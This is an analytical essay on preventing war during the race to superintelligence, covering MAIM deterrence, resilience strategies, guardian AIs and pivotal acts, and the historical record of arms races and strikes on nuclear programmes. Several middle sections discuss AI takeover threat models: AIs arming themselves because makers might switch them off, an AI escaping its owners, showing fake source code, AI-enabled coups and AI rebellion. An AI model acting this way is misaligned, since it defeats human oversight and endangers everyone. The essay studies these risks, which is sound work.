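Deterrence also fails if a state expects to be attacked however it behaves. Under MAIM, a government that holds back has to believe that its rivals will leave its ordinary AI projects alone and are not secretly preparing their own bid for ASI. Both are hard to believe. Sabotaging even a harmless project would help the attacker in the race if it succeeded, and for that reason sabotage is each side's best choice in Root's basic model. As part of their wider strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that the United States compete hard in AI and keep advanced chips from spreading. Beijing could see this as an attempt to use threats to protect an American lead.

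A leader's promises of restraint face the difficulties that bargaining theory predicts. Inspection would help, but RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* notes that a government must first be able to see what its own companies are doing, or it can't prove to anyone else that it is complying. In the paper's game model, each state chooses how closely to oversee its own AI industry and then, until AGI arrives, repeatedly decides whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe discourages some cheating, but a state that cheats just to get AGI first will stop only if others can detect the cheating.

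In the model, inspection also deters cheating less as AGI gets closer, because less time remains to punish a cheat. At that stage, only penalties that would still matter after AGI arrived could deter cheating. RAND recommends that states devise these penalties early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

### Restraint, assurance and resilience

A state is less likely to attack if it has less reason to do so or expects to gain less from it. MAIM is meant to reduce the motive by discouraging bids for dominance, and the remote data centres it proposes would reduce deaths if an attack happened anyway. But it deliberately keeps the gain from attacking high, because the threat of sabotage works only while projects remain vulnerable.

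Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers avoided direct war during the Cold War because neither could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would first formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. It would also make its society and AI industry resilient through better cyber defence, spare capacity and recovery plans.

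The commitments are intended to weaken the motive for an attack, while spare capacity and dispersed data centres reduce what an attacker would gain. Wider preparations limit the damage, including damage from terrorists or from an AI that escapes control. RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) makes resilience the central goal of AI policy in general, defining it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is a small precedent for the commitments, and RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) suggests building on it.

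Mazarr's plan depends on ASI arriving gradually. He expects a thousand small steps and uneven progress across fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use, so no one could gain total dominance at a single moment. If he is wrong, a pledge not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. METR's findings at Anthropic make a long, gradual transition less certain than it looked when he wrote. They don't refute him, because slow factories and laboratory trials could still limit the effects of faster AI research.

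Frelinger and Mueller give similar advice in their AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it. To do this, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they compare the transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where the crew has limited control and must first keep the boat upright.

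The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, in which a country able to "ride out" an attack did not have to respond at once. In the 1950s, each superpower worried that a surprise attack might disarm it. By the late 1960s, their arsenals were much more likely to survive, so leaders could take more time in a crisis. Rideout mainly reduces the gain from attacking, and it also limits the damage from any attack that still occurs. It does less to reduce the fear that motivates an attack. If the United States could replace a data centre in a month, China might lose interest in bombing it but would still fear the AI being developed there.

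The two approaches conflict here because MAIM keeps projects exposed, while Rideout and Mazarr's plan protects them. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI, and they name Russia as a state that might do so. Protection is probably the better choice if governments are more likely to attack needlessly than to need to attack. But if a rival were about to gain permanent control over everyone else, its well-protected data centres would leave other states with only violent options. Hiding those data centres would make matters worse, because nobody could then check what they were being used for.

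### One blocker, several or a joint decision

States could instead give an international body the power to inspect large AI projects and halt dangerous ones. Members would have less reason to attack if they trusted the body to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence. They would also gain less from attacking, because an attacker could lose its own access to chips. An order to shut down a project would do far less damage than a missile. Without that trust, members would keep their own plans for sabotage and use the inspectors' reports to choose targets.

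Much depends on how many governments must agree before anyone acts. The table's assumptions are that each government independently recognises 90% of real bids for dominance and mistakes 5% of harmless projects for such bids, and that every attempt to stop a project succeeds.

| Who can stop a project | Harmless projects stopped | Real bids stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One blocker | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of three states, as under MAIM | 14% | 99.9% |
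| Two of three, by majority vote | 0.7% | 97% |
| All three together | 0.01% | 73% |

Three independent blockers almost never miss a real bid, but they stop nearly three times as many harmless projects as one blocker does. A majority vote misses fewer real bids and stops fewer harmless projects than a single blocker. This advantage shrinks if the governments rely on the same faulty intelligence, because they would then make the same mistakes. A great power might demand a veto over decisions about its own projects, and the other members could not then vote to stop its bid. If a great power without a veto ignored an order to stop, the other members would have to consider using force against a nuclear-armed country.

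The figures for a single blocker leave out its own project, which nobody else can stop. The strongest argument for mutual vulnerability is that it lets several states resist a bid for dominance by any one of them, including the leader. But each state also has to worry about the others' mistakes. Arnold describes a government that believes its rival suspects it of being close to ASI. It expects an attack and strikes first, although neither side may have been near ASI. With a single blocker, the weaker states may have the same fear, but fewer governments can act on it.

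Which approach is safer also depends on how long mutual blocking lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a single blocker's confrontation with its rivals carries a one-off 15% risk of war, while mutual blocking carries a 3% risk each year. Mutual blocking is then safer if it lasts five years or less, but after ten years its total risk is about 26%. Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. Its safety therefore depends on how soon rivals who are threatening to sabotage each other can agree on inspections.

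## Arguments about one person or one AI blocking all others

Other governments can threaten or negotiate with a state that tries to block all its rivals, because it has cities, borders and officials who can sign a treaty. A single person or AI powerful enough to try this may have none of these. Many writers on the subject began by hoping that a lone guardian could stop dangerous AI where governments had failed.

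### The idea of a guardian

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or an upload that has become superintelligent. A good singleton could prevent arms races that independent states might be unable to stop. Nobody can defeat a singleton once it exists, so Bostrom's warning about conflict concerns the transition. Creating a singleton by force could be damaging while its opponents still have significant power, and so could trying to prevent one.

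Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary AI guardian. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would be to avoid rapidly changing its own intelligence, to prevent technologies that threatened its work, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People could use that time to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. Goertzel thinks the guardian would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stays friendly while it improves itself.

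Goertzel admits that installing the Nanny would require either closer cooperation between powerful governments than exists today or one party acting without permission. If one party acted alone, other states would have to rely on an unenforceable promise that the Nanny would step down in 200 years. The Nanny would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose. This protects humanity as a whole better than it protects any one country. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so the Nanny could disarm both without necessarily breaking the rule.

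*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) sorts proposals by how many superintelligent AIs they would allow. To prevent any from being built, states might ban AI or destroy the means of making it. If there is only one, the first AI might seize world power, or an international project might build a guardian AI. Many AIs might police each other. A further group of proposals makes humans part of the AI. This group includes the purest case of a super-individual, in which somebody uploads a single human mind that then prevents any other superintelligence from emerging.

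*Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, an earlier version of the survey by Turchin and Denkenberger, calls this upload an "AI king". It would get most of its power from fast hardware. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a normal human mind would have nearly three years to think for every day that passed outside. *First human upload as AI Nanny* presents such a guardian as less risky than other AIs because it would be more like people. But some people want to rule others, and the survey accepts that everything would depend on the ethics of the person chosen.

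### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), argued that a careful leading project isn't enough to keep the world safe, because two years after the leader became able to destroy the world with AI, five other actors would be able to do so, and weaker ones would follow. Whoever had AGI first would therefore need to use it for a "pivotal act" that prevented others from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power such an act would take. In his view, an AI weak enough to be harmless would also be too weak to stop anyone else.

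The broader definition on the forum LessWrong covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, so they can do nearly two centuries of work on AI safety in a week. The plan involves no attack, but a rival government that found out might be alarmed.

Andrew Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that a plan to shut down all other projects by force does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff who change jobs take their knowledge of the plan with them. Other companies learn that the team is willing to destroy their property, so they hurry and take more risks. Inside the team, people start to suspect colleagues who have doubts. If the team builds a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

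Critch thinks humanity should have tools for destroying dangerous hardware in an emergency, but doesn't think AI developers should build them. Developers could instead show influential outsiders what their systems can do and help them regulate AI. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would take more coordination but might require less extreme risks.

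One reader replied that the world hasn't even banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and should be much easier to ban than AI. This reader thought a lone actor was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than the major governments acting together. Another pointed out that countries would rebuild their chip factories after an attack and treat the attacker as an enemy. To make the ban last, the team would need to be able to defeat every army, and would probably have to become a world government.

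Whether one actor should try to block all others depends heavily on how likely disaster is if nobody acts. In a hypothetical example, governments acting together have a 2% chance of stopping dangerous AI, while a lone actor has a 20% chance but adds a 30% risk of war. If unstopped AI is certain to kill everyone, the lone plan lowers the risk of extinction by 18 percentage points, which justifies the added risk of war unless the war would be more than 60% as bad as extinction. If unstopped AI has only a 10% chance of killing everyone, the reduction is 1.8 points and the threshold falls to 6%. Counting only deaths, the risk of a war that killed more than about 500 million people would then outweigh that benefit. Yudkowsky and Critch could therefore agree about how rivals would react and still disagree about the plan.

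Critch was writing about companies, but the objection is stronger when governments are involved. Turchin and Denkenberger note that an American AI shutting down a Chinese one would be an act of war under international law. They think that even the intention to build an AI for this purpose could provoke a nuclear strike. If the developers have announced that their AI will attack as soon as it is ready, other governments have another reason to strike first, which is to pre-empt that attack, and they have to do so before the AI is ready.

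### What changes when the blocker isn't a state

An AI has no cities for other states to threaten, and a person who commands an AI may not care about losing any. Other states could still threaten to destroy the blocker itself, since even an AI needs chips and electricity, but they couldn't carry out that threat in part. In a conflict between states, one side can make a limited attack, such as sinking a single ship, that leaves the other with much still to lose.

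The lack of smaller targets could also make a war harder to limit. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work best when each side can respond to the other in kind. If there are no AI civilians, humans can't offer to spare them in return for the safety of human civilians. Data centres may also be in cities, where an attack on the AI would kill people.

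In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total war. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Humans and AIs would have no earlier wars with each other to give them that confidence.

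A guardian that cares about people could be coerced by threats to harm them. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine two benevolent AIs that blackmail each other by threatening to torture humans. A government could use the same threat against a guardian, and the more ruthless the government was, the more believable the threat would be.

A super-individual might also act in secret. If training runs failed in three countries in the same month, each government would probably suspect the others before it suspected a person nobody had heard of. The governments couldn't deter an attacker they didn't know about, and they might retaliate against each other, which could start a war. But the super-individual couldn't bargain with them without revealing that it existed.

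Once the blocker revealed itself, governments would have to guess how strong it was. Goldstein points out that scores on AI tests don't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and that many people may assume an AI could never be a serious opponent. In the bargaining model, if war would destroy 20% of the prize, a government that felt certain of winning would insist on at least 80%. No deal would then be possible if the AI thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning, because it would expect to gain more by fighting than the 20% left for it.

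A state at war can replace a president who dies, but a lone person or AI blocking all rivals may have no successor, so governments might hope to end the conflict with one raid. Knowing this, the blocker would have good reason to disable anyone who could find it, and both sides would then gain from striking first. An AI could protect itself by making copies, but a copy with different goals would be a new rival. If the AI failed, its weapons might keep fighting with nobody left to order a surrender.

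Agreements would be difficult even if both sides wanted them. No one has recognised authority to sign a treaty for an AI that has escaped its owners, and a private person who controls an AI can't make promises for a country. Goldstein adds that many of the likely terms would change the balance of power. An AI would become weaker immediately if it accepted an off switch, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself. He suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, so that both sides would lose trade in a war. He also suggests giving them a territory such as Antarctica, because a war over a border would be easier to limit.

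A single agent could be easier to trust than a state in one respect, because it has no elections that could bring in a new leader who breaks its promises. An AI might even reveal its source code to prove its intentions. However, Turchin and Denkenberger note that it could show fake code, and Goldstein stresses how little people can learn about the plans of today's AI systems by looking inside them.

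### Why a guardian would arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI with goals that affect the whole world will try to arm itself, whatever those goals are, because its makers might switch it off, states might attack it, and other teams might build a rival. Turchin and Denkenberger define arms as any instrument that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, which includes hacking tools. A benevolent AI has the same motive to arm itself, because it can't protect people from AIs it can't defeat.

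The first AI might have very little time to block its rivals. If 1,000 teams were due to finish at random times over one year, the first two AIs would appear only about eight hours apart. Turchin and Denkenberger admit that most teams aren't trying to build AGI, so the gap should be longer. A young AI with little time to act might choose crude methods, such as provoking a nuclear war to destroy its rivals, while a more advanced AI could disarm them without killing anyone.

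Goertzel considered a similar argument, that any AI would seek power and resources. He answered that it applies to an AI competing with equals, and that the Nanny would have none. This answer works only after the Nanny has won, because until then an AI ordered to prevent all rivals has more reason than most AIs to arm itself.

The argument from goals shows what a rational AI would have reason to do, and it is weaker for AIs with modest goals. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect an AI that cooperates with its makers to beat one that must first escape from them, and they think the cooperating AI's makers would probably be military. If so, a lone AI is less likely to block all others than an AI working with an army, and that army's country would still have cities that others could threaten.

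### Is a moderately strong blocker the most dangerous?

The danger of war seems greatest when the person or AI trying to block all others is moderately powerful. Police can arrest a person whose AI is only slightly better than everyone else's, and engineers can disconnect a weak AI that misbehaves. A stronger blocker might be able to black out a country but still lose to several countries acting together, so they would have reason to combine and attack before it grew. If a blocker could disable every army in an afternoon, few governments would organise any resistance.

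Turchin and Denkenberger give this some support, since they expect that a smaller gap in power between an AI and nation states could make a conflict more violent. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power because, he argues, much weaker ones pose little risk and much stronger ones would not need strategy against humans. This is a reason to apply theories of war to AIs in that range, but it doesn't show that war is most likely there.

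In a toy model of the claim, the blocker knows its chance of winning a war, and the probability that it goes ahead equals that chance. States resist with a probability equal to their own estimate of their chance of winning. War happens only if the blocker goes ahead and the states resist.

| Blocker's chance of winning | States' estimate of that chance | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
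| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 81% |

If states judge the blocker's strength correctly, war is most likely when the blocker is about as strong as its opponents. But a very strong blocker that looks weak is far more likely to end up in a war than one that is visibly as strong as its opponents. This is a serious problem for a super-individual, which would probably have hidden its strength to survive.

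States may also attack a blocker preventively while it is still weak, as they might attack a project that planned a pivotal act. The risk of war could then be highest at the beginning, when an attack is most likely to work.

A blocker has to pass through a middle range of power before its power becomes overwhelming, and the total risk of war depends on how long that takes. If the risk is 10% per month, it adds up to 72% over a year but less than 1% over two days. A sudden rise therefore seems safer, but Goldstein cites research that leaders treat a fast shift in power as a sign that it will be a large one, which makes them more willing to attack. A sudden rise avoids war most reliably when nobody sees it coming, but that also means nobody has a chance to object beforehand.

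States may fail to unite against a blocker even when they could defeat it together. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate, and uses it to suggest that a wide variety of AIs would find it harder to unite against humans. The example applies equally to governments, since a blocker that could cripple only six countries might still deter twenty if each feared being one of the six.

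### Peace without safety

An actor powerful enough to block all rivals might cause a disaster without a war. Yudkowsky imagines a hostile superintelligence that kills everyone on Earth within the same second, before anyone could fight back. A comparison that counts only wars would leave out this outcome.

A less extreme blocker could leave everyone alive but powerless. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that if an AI secretly disabled a country's nuclear weapons, the country would regard this as an act of war, even if outsiders saw no violence. Its people would have lost their ability to influence the future. Bostrom warns that when one state goes bad, others can invade it, take in its refugees or overtake it, but nobody could do this to a bad singleton from outside. A singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might last forever.

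### Coups and civil war

A person who wanted to block every AI project in the world would probably have to deal with their own government first. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

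If the coup succeeded quickly, the plotters would control a state, including its army and perhaps its nuclear weapons. Other countries could again threaten its cities, although a ruler who no longer depended on the population might care less about losing them. If the coup succeeded only partly, the country could fall into civil war. Foreign governments might then intervene to secure the nuclear weapons or capture the AI, which could turn the civil war into a war between states.

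The plotters could also lose power to their own AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power this way has to trust the AI and can't easily use humans to check on it. That would make it much easier for an AI with its own goals to take power.

Goldstein describes how AIs could start a civil war without human plotters. AIs treated as slaves would have a strong incentive to rebel. A rebellion in a weak state might succeed and create an AI state, which could later fight wars with other countries. He proposes giving AIs some political rights within existing democracies, so that they identify with those countries. He also suggests that strong states could promise to intervene against an AI revolution. That might deter a rebellion, but rival powers could disagree about whether one was under way.

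### Would a guardian be worth the risk?

The case for a guardian is strongest if many actors will eventually be able to build a catastrophic AI. If each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is 26% with six actors and 79% with thirty. A guardian that blocked them all but carried a 40% risk of an equally bad war would be a poor choice with six actors and a good one with thirty. A guardian might also leave people quite free. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent singleton could enforce a few basic rules and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

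Supporters of a limited guardian could reduce the risk of war by getting most governments to build it together. Turchin and Denkenberger think this might happen after a visible disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that wrecked infrastructure in many countries. A few states might still refuse to join, and the members might use force against them.

Opponents can answer that governments able to agree on a guardian could probably also agree on inspections, which are easier to reverse. Turchin and Denkenberger also report Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the problems of making a self-improving AI safe. Turchin and Denkenberger expect cautious people to hold back from acting alone, which leaves the decision to those who like risk and want power. This is probably the best argument against a guardian that one person imposes, because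 it would apply even if the technology worked perfectly.

A jointly built guardian would still need an off switch, and governments would have to decide who could use it. If any one of five governments could turn the guardian off, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so in a given year, the guardian would have a 59% chance of lasting the year. If all five had to agree to turn it off, one government that benefited from a faulty guardian could keep it running.

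## The historical record of arms races and attacks on weapons programmes

States have often raced each other for weapons, and several have used force to stop a rival from getting them. No guardian AI has ever existed, and these cases involved battleships and atomic bombs, so they are better evidence of how governments behave under such pressure than of how AI would change that behaviour.

### Counting wars after arms races

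Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, came to blame the First World War on the arms race before it. The peacemakers of 1919 agreed and made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that the 1930s seemed to prove Grey wrong, because war came after France, Britain and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

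In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) measured how fast each side had been arming before 99 disputes between states. Wallace multiplied the two rates to get an index meant to be high only if both sides were arming quickly. Disputes that followed an arms race by this measure nearly always led to war, while other disputes hardly ever did.

Diehl (1983) criticised Wallace's coding in a reply and could not reproduce the result. Miller (2025), a political scientist, explains that Wallace's index could also register a build-up by one side alone. Most of the wars in Wallace's data were parts of the two world wars, which Wallace split into separate pairs of countries. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested different combinations of arms race measures and dispute lists and found a link with all of them. Miller repeated the exercise with newer data on confrontations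 between rivals, counting a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl's gap could easily be due to chance. With only 13 disputes after arms races, one more war would have raised the rate from 23% to 31%. Sample also found that many of the arms races that had supposedly ended peacefully were followed within five years by war between the same countries. The most believable estimate is that a dispute is about three times as likely to lead to war after an arms race as without one, though Miller warns that his measure of military build-ups is still unfinished.

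Arms races could still prevent wars by frightening states out of starting disputes. A study that looks only at disputes would miss this. On Sample's figures, an arms race that prevented more than two thirds of disputes would reduce the number of wars, even though each remaining dispute was more likely to lead to war. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, tested this by identifying arms races between "strategic rivals" from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races came with more disputes and more wars, which is strong evidence against the idea that arms races usually deter conflict.

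Showing that the arms races caused the wars is harder, because rivals who expect to fight also have good reason to arm. Suppose that one dispute in five is between bitter enemies, and that half of these disputes follow an arms race, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose also that 30% of disputes between bitter enemies and 5% of the others lead to war, with or without an arms race. War then follows 23% of the disputes with an arms race and 8% of the rest. These figures are close to those in Miller's data, even though arms races have no effect on the risk of war in this example.

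Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests that could separate a direct effect of arms races on war from an indirect or spurious one. Gibler and colleagues took a first step by modelling the outbreak of disputes separately from their escalation, and they still found a link. But no statistical model can fully measure how much two governments hate or fear each other. The United States and China were rivals before either worried about superintelligence, so part of the danger that seems to come from an AI race would exist without the race.

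Most wars also happen without an arms race. In Miller's data, 180 of the 200 wars had no mutual build-up before them. A state that ended the race by blocking all its rivals would not necessarily end the disputes that start most wars, such as those over territory.

### Battleships and missiles

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships from the late 1890s. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete. Britain had far more of the old ships than Germany, so it lost much of its lead through its own breakthrough. A leading AI company could likewise lose much of its lead if it discovered a method that let rivals compete with fewer chips.

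The race also gave the leading power a reason to attack. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king thought the idea was mad. In 1909, after a scare that Germany was building faster than it admitted, Britain decided to order eight new battleships instead of four.

By 1912 Britain had in effect won the naval race, and Germany was moving money from its navy to its army. War came two years later from a crisis in the Balkans, not from the naval race, and Britain joined after Germany invaded Belgium. But the race had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, and Britain and France had divided the seas between their fleets. An AI race could similarly harden alliances and widen a war that began over something else, such as Taiwan.

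The United States and the Soviet Union raced for four decades without fighting a full-scale war against each other. A bigger navy could win a war at sea, but once both sides could retaliate after a surprise attack, neither could protect its cities by building more nuclear weapons. From the 1970s the two governments also agreed to limit their arsenals, and later to reduce them.

The superpowers stayed at peace with each other but backed opposite sides in the Korean and Vietnam wars. In *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Draper (2020) cites estimates of about three million deaths in each war. In a chapter on assessing the risk of nuclear use, Bennett identifies twelve cases in which leaders used, seriously contemplated or might have considered using nuclear weapons, and thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation.

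The fact that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war is weak evidence of how dangerous the arms race was. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% a year, the world would still have had a 45% chance of getting through forty years without one. The Cold War does show that two hostile states can survive a long arms race when neither can disarm the other, but this is reassuring about an AI race only while no state can disarm its rivals.

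### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest historical case to a leading state that could try to block every rival. The American government first tried to block rivals by agreement.

On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors, and send inspectors into every country. It would punish violations, and no great power could use a veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

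The American plan put international control first, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before that. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed because it needed Soviet consent.

Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. Under Baruch's timetable, Stalin would have had to open a closed country to inspectors and stop his bomb programme while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified period. Even after giving them up, the Americans would still have known how to build more. This is an almost pure example of the commitment problem, and an American offer to share control of ASI after everyone else had stopped would face the same problem.

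Draper attributes the Cold War to the plan's failure. That is probably too strong, because the two powers were already quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Germany and Iran. A nuclear agreement might have made their rivalry less dangerous, but the rivalry would have made it hard to reach.

The other way to keep the monopoly was to attack the Soviet Union. Several prominent people discussed it, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviets with war if they refused international control. President Truman never adopted the idea. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, a major review of American strategy rejected preventive war. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for such a war in a speech that August, the administration disowned the speech.

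In the worked example of preventive war, a leader guarding a monopoly had the lowest threshold for attack, yet the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. One reason is that it could not be confident of winning without heavy losses. It had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, and it could not have been sure of delivering them. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Americans had also just fought a world war, and many of them, including Truman, thought it would be wrong to start another.

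American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets first tested one on August 29, 1949. Overestimating the American lead by nearly four years may have helped to keep the peace, because a government that thinks it has time may see no need to attack until it is too late.

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a monopolist can choose not to attack, but the United States was weaker than the word "monopoly" suggests because nuclear weapons took years to produce in large numbers. A state with the first ASI might be in a different position, since ASI might quickly find ways to make an attack easier.

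### Attacks that never happened

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers both attacks on weapons programmes and cases in which governments considered an attack but decided against it. A list of bombed reactors would leave out the second group and so make attacks seem more common than they are.

President Kennedy seriously considered using force to delay China's first bomb. His officials discussed hitting Chinese nuclear plants with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. Fuhrmann attributes the decision partly to the expected military consequences of an attack.

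Kennedy had worried that China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. But China promised on the day of its first test never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept its arsenal small for decades. An American attack on its nuclear programme would have risked a war to prevent a danger that turned out much smaller than the Americans feared.

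The Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme five years later, when China already had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a river island in March 1969. That summer Soviet officials hinted at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites, and one of them asked an American official how the United States would react. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing and put their forces on alert in October. They also agreed to border talks, and the Soviet Union did not attack. The threats may have helped persuade China to negotiate, but China kept its nuclear weapons.

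Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but dropped it at the last minute, partly because India feared international condemnation. Pakistani officials considered striking Indian nuclear plants in 1984. Egypt made plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant in the 1970s. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme, until a diplomatic agreement temporarily ended the crisis.

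Fuhrmann describes ten pairs of countries in which one considered or planned an attack on the other's programme but did not carry it out. By 2012, attacks outside an existing war had occurred in only two other pairs, Israel against Iraq and Israel against Syria, which is two out of twelve, or 17%. Adding the Israeli and American attacks on Iran raises the share to four out of fourteen, or 29%. One confrontation can change the estimate that much, and historians have surely missed some plans that stayed secret.

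### Which programmes attract attacks?

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states had opposed foreign policy interests.

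Other researchers re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's code and got the same estimate for past violence, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but its size is uncertain. The re-run did not test whether other reasonable ways of analysing the data would give the same answer.

A Chinese ASI project would meet all three conditions from the American point of view, since the two countries fought in Korea. An American project would meet two of them from the Chinese point of view. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although several democracies also built or considered building the bomb. Most of those democracies were allies of the states best able to attack them, so democracy itself may have offered less protection than the record of strikes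 suggests.

In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) found that neither expected military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary diplomatic and military consequences would protect an AI project. But no target in the data had nuclear weapons, so the finding does not show that governments would risk nuclear retaliation.

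### From Osirak to Stuxnet

Most attacks on nuclear facilities took place during wars that had already started for other reasons. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and hundreds of Allied bombs set back its production by only a few months in 1943. Iranian jets slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr later in the same war. In 1991 American aircraft did not attack some Iraqi nuclear plants because the United States did not know they existed.

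The table compares five better-known operations outside those wars.

| Operation | Attacker | Response | Delay to the programme | Did war follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No direct retaliation | Disputed, and weapons work intensified | No |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israel | No military retaliation | Syria did not rebuild the reactor | No |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered 2010 | Probably the United States and Israel | Probably cyberattacks | Temporary | No |
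| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Missiles and drones | A few months by one early estimate | Yes, for twelve days |
| Iran, from February 2026 | United States and Israel | Attacks across the region and closure of the Strait of Hormuz | Unclear | Yes, still unresolved in December |

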